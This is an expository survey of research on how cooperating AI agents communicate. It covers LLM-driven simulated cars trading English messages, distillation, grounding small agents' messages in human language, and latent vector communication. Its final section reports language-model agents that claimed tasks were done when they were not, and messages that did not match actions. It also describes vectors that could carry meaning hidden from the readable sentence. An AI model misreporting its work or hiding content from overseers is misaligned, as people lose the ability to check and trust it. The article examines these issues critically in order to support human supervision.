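In 2025 and 2026, researchers still rarely ran human trials of codes that agents had developed among themselves. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) calls the interpretability of emergent languages and their fit with human understanding a notable gap in the research. It tests its method for interpreting messages on a guessing game between two agents. In some 2025 experiments, people did develop shared names with a machine, but only in naming games.

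Related work on interfaces suggests that different people need different signals. Karten and colleagues had proposed that the best message frequency might vary from person to person. In *A Modular Haptic Display with Reconfigurable Signals for Personalized Information Transfer*, Alvarez Valdivia, Christie and colleagues (2025) built inflatable rings that give the wearer instructions by squeezing a finger. For each user, an algorithm chose among signals based on pressure, frequency and contact area. In studies with 13 participants, people made fewer errors with the recommended signals but did not always like them best. The researchers designed the signals themselves, so this was not an emergent code.

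An interface can also develop its signals together with the person who uses it. In *LIMIT* (2023), the signals may seem random at first, but the interface gradually learns to match each piece of information with a signal that the person responds to consistently. In a study with sounds, images and touch, people completed tasks faster with this interface than with the alternatives. Karten and colleagues' agents, by contrast, had fixed their code before any person joined them. A car could combine the two approaches by exchanging messages with other cars in a common code while its display adapts to its driver.

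## Cars that talk to each other in English

Karten and colleagues needed a separate program to show drivers what their agents' tokens meant. Cars that communicated in English wouldn't need one, and cars from different makers could understand each other without first learning a common code. *SafeCoop* (2025) adds that such messages are compact and can convey what a car has detected, along with its intentions and reasons.

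In *CoopReflect*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) put large language models in control of simulated cars and let them exchange messages in English. The models could already use English, so they had to learn only which messages to send and how to respond to them.

### Hidden cars and conflicting plans

The researchers built six dangerous scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA. Three resemble the COOPERNAUT tests, which Cui also worked on: overtaking a broken-down truck, turning left, and crossing a junction while another car runs a red light. As in those tests, one car is hidden from another, and only a vehicle with a better view can warn of it.

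In the other three, two cars with radios have conflicting plans. One is trying to overtake while the other is coming toward it, merge onto a highway where the other is driving, or cross the other's lane to reach an exit.

Instead of camera or LiDAR data, the language models received a program's written description of what was visible from each car, including the speeds and locations of other vehicles. Each description left out vehicles hidden from that car, but it was also free of perception errors.

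Every half second of simulated time, each model wrote a message and chose a command such as "go", "stop" or "slow down". Ordinary control software turned the command into steering, throttle and braking, and the other cars received the message before their next decision. In the scenarios with conflicting plans, a mediator let only one car send at a time, though real traffic would have no such mediator.

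In one red-light trial, a stopped truck reported the speed and position of the car running the light. It added, "Vehicle 241, please remain stationary until I confirm the threat has stopped." Vehicle 241 had a green light but stayed where it was.

### Learning by debriefing

CoopReflect doesn't change the weights of the language model. It changes the prompt, the text that the model reads before each decision. When a trial fails because the cars cooperated badly, their models hold a debriefing:

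1. The simulator reports what went wrong, for example that two vehicles collided after 2 seconds.
2. Each model reviews four moments from its own car's record.
3. One model proposes a strategy for all the cars, and the others revise it in turn.
4. Each model summarizes the lessons for its own car, and the summary becomes part of that car's prompt in later trials.

The method picks the four moments at random, with probabilities in proportion to

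1 + 2 · (another car is present) + 5 · max(2 − seconds until collision, 0) + 10 · (the action contributed to the collision)

plus smaller terms for cars that stand still too long. Each condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. A wrong command half a second before a crash has a weight of 1 + 2 + 7.5 + 10 = 20.5, compared with 1 for a moment on an empty road.

This is a form of centralized training with decentralized execution. The models pool their experience between trials, but during a trial each car drives using only its own view and notes and the messages it receives.

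In one training run, the notes for overtaking the truck ended up with two short messages, "hold" and "go". The truck watched the oncoming lane and sent one of them, and the car behind pulled out only if it received "go" and its own sensors also showed that the lane was clear. Cui and colleagues found that the models had trouble understanding each other's long messages, which led to these shorter ones. The rule is also safe if a message gets lost, because a car that receives nothing waits.

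### What messages and debriefing added

The table shows the percentage of cars that reached their goal in time, followed by the percentage that collided. The remaining cars ran out of time. "Untrained" cars reasoned step by step but had no lessons from earlier trials. In the "reflecting" groups, each model reviewed its failures alone.

| Scenario | Untrained, silent | Untrained, messages | Reflecting, silent | Reflecting, messages | Debriefing, messages |
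|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, hidden car | 0 / 93 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 88 | 34 / 63 | 94 / 1 |
| Red light | 7 / 93 | 39 / 60 | 6 / 94 | 48 / 38 | 93 / 0 |
| Left turn | 7 / 93 | 14 / 86 | 23 / 77 | 48 / 51 | 92 / 7 |
| Overtaking, conflicting plans | 7 / 90 | 12 / 88 | 37 / 33 | 43 / 56 | 96 / 3 |
| Highway merge | 0 / 100 | 33 / 67 | 84 / 15 | 80 / 20 | 93 / 7 |
| Highway exit | 66 / 33 | 47 / 53 | 67 / 33 | 46 / 54 | 81 / 18 |

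Reasoning alone did not produce coordination. Some untrained models did not send the others the information they needed. In other cases the messages made sense to a human, but the receiving cars didn't act on them. The drivers were copies of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Much stronger models exist now, and Cui and colleagues left open whether models built for reasoning would do better.

Messages mattered where another vehicle was hidden. The best silent method succeeded in only 36 percent of left turns, 7 percent of red-light trials and 4 percent of attempts to overtake with a hidden car approaching. The debriefed cars had learned more than to stay put. Half of their training trials in these scenarios were safe ones in which they had to keep moving, and they succeeded in at least 99 percent of safe test trials.

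The evidence that talking helps is weaker when cars' plans conflict. Silent cars that reflected alone merged about as well as cars that exchanged messages, and they exited better. When the merging cars were placed at random, silent cars that looked up corrected examples from their own past succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for debriefed cars, whose results varied widely between runs.

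Cui and colleagues tested debriefing only in cars that could also send messages, so it isn't clear how much the messages added to the agreed strategy. Two cars that have settled in a debriefing who gives way may not need to discuss it again on the road. Testing a group of debriefed cars that couldn't send messages would have shown this.

COOPERNAUT succeeded in 81 to 91 percent of trials in the three hidden-car scenarios, slightly fewer than the debriefed cars, but it had to interpret LiDAR data itself. Each English message took up less than 300 bytes, under half a percent of the size of a COOPERNAUT message.

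### From ten seconds to half a second

GPT-4o mini took about 10 seconds to make each decision, while the simulation paused. A real car at 50 km/h would travel about 140 meters in that time.

Cui and colleagues therefore used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. They collected the successful trials from all six scenarios and trained DistilGPT2, a much smaller language model, to produce the same messages and commands without the reasoning in between. A decision now took between 0.14 and 0.45 seconds, depending mostly on the length of the message. In 0.45 seconds, the same car would travel about 6 meters.

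The small model succeeded 83 to 100 percent of the time across all six scenarios, and in four of them it did better than the debriefed cars it imitated. But in the safe version of overtaking the truck, it succeeded only 14 percent of the time because it was too cautious to pull out. In an equal mix of safe and dangerous trials, it would get past the truck only about half the time.

Cui and colleagues leave tests with human drivers to future work, and say they did not try to make the system fully usable for humans, for instance by requiring short messages in real time. The small model's longest messages were about 300 bytes, or roughly 50 words. At four words per second, a driver would need about 12 seconds to read one, and in that time the same car could send 24 more. In the human trials at the traffic junction, people did slightly better with fewer messages.

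Negotiation in English can also stall. In *CoLMIN*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a car turning left and a car going straight that each propose one plan, expect the other to yield and keep repeating themselves. In their method, a language model generates several joint plans in each round, and an evaluator scores them. The negotiation ends when a plan scores high enough or a fixed number of rounds has passed. In a difficult lane-changing scenario, the method raised the success rate by 13 percent. At an ordinary junction, however, the rule that left-turning cars yield would determine who goes first without any messages.

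### Small agents that learn human words

The agents in most earlier experiments are small networks that decide quickly but develop codes people can't read. Some researchers keep these networks and link their messages to human language during training.

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, first had language models play a team task and recorded what they wrote in each situation. They then trained small agents, built much like IC3Net's, to minimize

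reinforcement-learning loss + λ · Σ [1 − cos(c, e)]

Here c is the agent's message, a list of 256 numbers. The recorded sentence for the same situation has an embedding e, a list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the second term rewards messages that resemble the sentence. The constant λ sets the weight of this term. To read a message, a person looks up the recorded sentence with the closest embedding, such as "moving down from (0, 3)".

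Toquebiau and colleagues, who taught predator agents a six-word language, had their agents send the words themselves. A rule-based program described each observation, and the agents learned to reproduce these descriptions word by word and to match descriptions to situations while practicing the task for reward.

Both approaches kept or improved performance. Li and colleagues' agents had little advantage over IC3Net in an easy predator-prey task, but they solved a harder search-and-rescue task in fewer steps than all the alternatives after the same amount of training. Toquebiau and colleagues' agents, whose messages averaged 1.19 words, learned faster than agents with emergent codes in three of five tasks and had the best final performance in all five.

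Toquebiau and colleagues also tested their own version of Li and colleagues' method. It usually beat the other emergent codes, but when two agents had to find matching landmarks, they did about as badly with it as with no messages. Its messages contained only 4 numbers instead of 256, which may have hurt its performance.

Agents that learned to describe what they saw but never sent a message did better than silent agents without this training, apparently because learning the descriptions helped their networks pick out the important parts of a scene. Comparing a language-trained team only with an ordinary silent team would therefore overstate the value of its messages.

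Li and colleagues tested cooperation with new partners by teaming two trained agents with a language model they had never worked with. The table shows the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better.

| Messages of the two trained agents | Prey visible nearby | Prey visible only on contact | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to English | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Learned with an autoencoder | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
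| None | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

Messages tied to English clearly helped in the last two tasks compared with no messages. They showed no clear advantage over autoencoder messages, which the language model had no way to understand. The differences in the two predator-prey tasks are small enough to be due to chance over 24 trials, and the autoencoder agents did better in search and rescue. A language model stood in for a person, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would work with these agents.

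Other designs use language models only before the agents start acting. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) trains an encoder on messages written by a language model, so that fast reinforcement-learning agents can respond to sentences they have never received. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bae, Park and colleagues have a language model write the protocol as code. They measure how well each agent can reconstruct the full situation from its messages, and the model revises the code twice to fill the gaps. Engineers can read the final code.

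Du, Wu and colleagues, in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, describe the problem as a conflict between good performance, short messages and messages that people can understand. Their method compresses observations into symbols, aligns the symbols with human concepts and trains agents to use them consistently. They report improvements on all three goals, so the goals may conflict less than this description suggests.

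### Language models that stop using words

While these researchers teach small agents to use human words, others are trying to get language models to communicate without words. In this approach, called latent communication, one model passes its internal numbers directly to another. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 works on it.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires another pass through the network, and the receiving model then has to process the whole message. Choosing a token also discards information. With a typical vocabulary, one token can carry about 15 bits, while the hidden state used to choose it can hold more than 40,000. The hidden state may also reflect other words the model could have produced and how uncertain the choice was.

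Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that this loss builds up over a conversation. Several internal states can lead to the same sentence, so a receiver can't tell which one the sender was in. For example, one truck may be 60 percent sure that the oncoming lane is clear and another 95 percent sure, yet both might send "go". If the receiver guesses wrong, it bases its reply on that mistake.

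However, a message doesn't have to reproduce the sender's whole state. Text is a serious bottleneck only when the receiver needs detail that the text leaves out. The truck could write "probably clear" or wait until it was surer. At the traffic junction, eight bits were enough to report a car's route and position, which is less than one token can carry. The predators that broadcast their raw observations did worse than those that sent a few words.

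The case for speed is stronger. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) presents a method in which agents send hidden states, and compressing these made the models run up to 24 times faster with competitive performance. The paper calls itself a feasibility study. Liu gives a general condition for when sending internal numbers saves time:

time saved > setup time + message size / bandwidth + time to align the models + time to insert the message

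A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each is about 131,000 bits. By a rough calculation, the vehicle radio in the COOPERNAUT study could send this in 18 milliseconds, much less time than the small driving model needed to write a long message.

Many latent methods instead send the key-value cache, the intermediate results a model stores for every token it has read. A model with 32 layers might store 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 16 bits each. The cache for a 500-token description would then be about 524 million bits, and sending it over the same radio would take more than a minute.

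Latent communication also works best between copies of the same model. Most methods in Liu's survey assume the agents are such copies, and models with different designs usually need extra training to use each other's numbers. Competing carmakers would have the same problem as with separately learned codes, but their cars could exchange English sentences without that training.

Liu concludes that internal numbers are better than text only in some cases. They suit closely connected agents when speed matters and nobody needs to read the intermediate messages. Text is better when people have to supervise the agents or when different organizations run them. A city could reasonably let the computers inside one bus exchange internal numbers but require readable messages between the bus and other vehicles.

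A hybrid channel could send vectors that contain the details, along with a short sentence that people can check. Liu recommends tying the two together cryptographically, because an attacker could otherwise change the vectors and leave the sentence intact. But this would only prove that both arrived as sent. A car could still send the sentence "I will yield" with vectors that lead the receiving car to expect the opposite.

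### Is a readable message a faithful one?

A message in plain English can also mislead if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the sender has observed or is about to do. In CoopReflect, the method that revised its messages and commands after failures did not always produce messages that matched the cars' actions. Cui and colleagues suspect this happened because the method never tested the revised messages in new conversations. Zhou and colleagues cite a similar problem outside driving, in which language-model agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not carried out the necessary actions.

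Translation can also hide a mismatch between a message and its English sentence. In Li and colleagues' method, the lookup always returns the closest recorded sentence, so a person reading the translations gets fluent English even when no sentence is very close to the message. When the recordings covered 75 percent of situations, the agents' messages in the other situations had an average similarity of 0.67 to the appropriate sentences. With 25 percent coverage, this fell to 0.19. The numbers in a message may also contain information that the sentence leaves out, which is impossible when agents send only words from a fixed list.

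Debriefing leaves a second readable record: the cars' notes on when to send "hold" and how to respond. An engineer can compare these notes with what the cars do. The distilled model, which has learned to imitate the messages and commands together, has no such notes, so someone checking it would have to rely on its behavior.

English makes such checks easier. If a car sends "I will remain stationary", a program can check whether its next command is "stop". If a truck reports that a lane is clear, the simulator can confirm it. Researchers can test the receiver by changing the message and observing the response, as in tests of positive listening. Toquebiau and colleagues did this by inserting messages about prey that did not exist. Agents generally became more likely to move in the stated direction, though the effect was less clear for "west".

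An engineer could run the same tests on a car that sends vectors, but would first have to find out what the vectors mean. A mistake in that translation could make a true message look false, or hide a false one.
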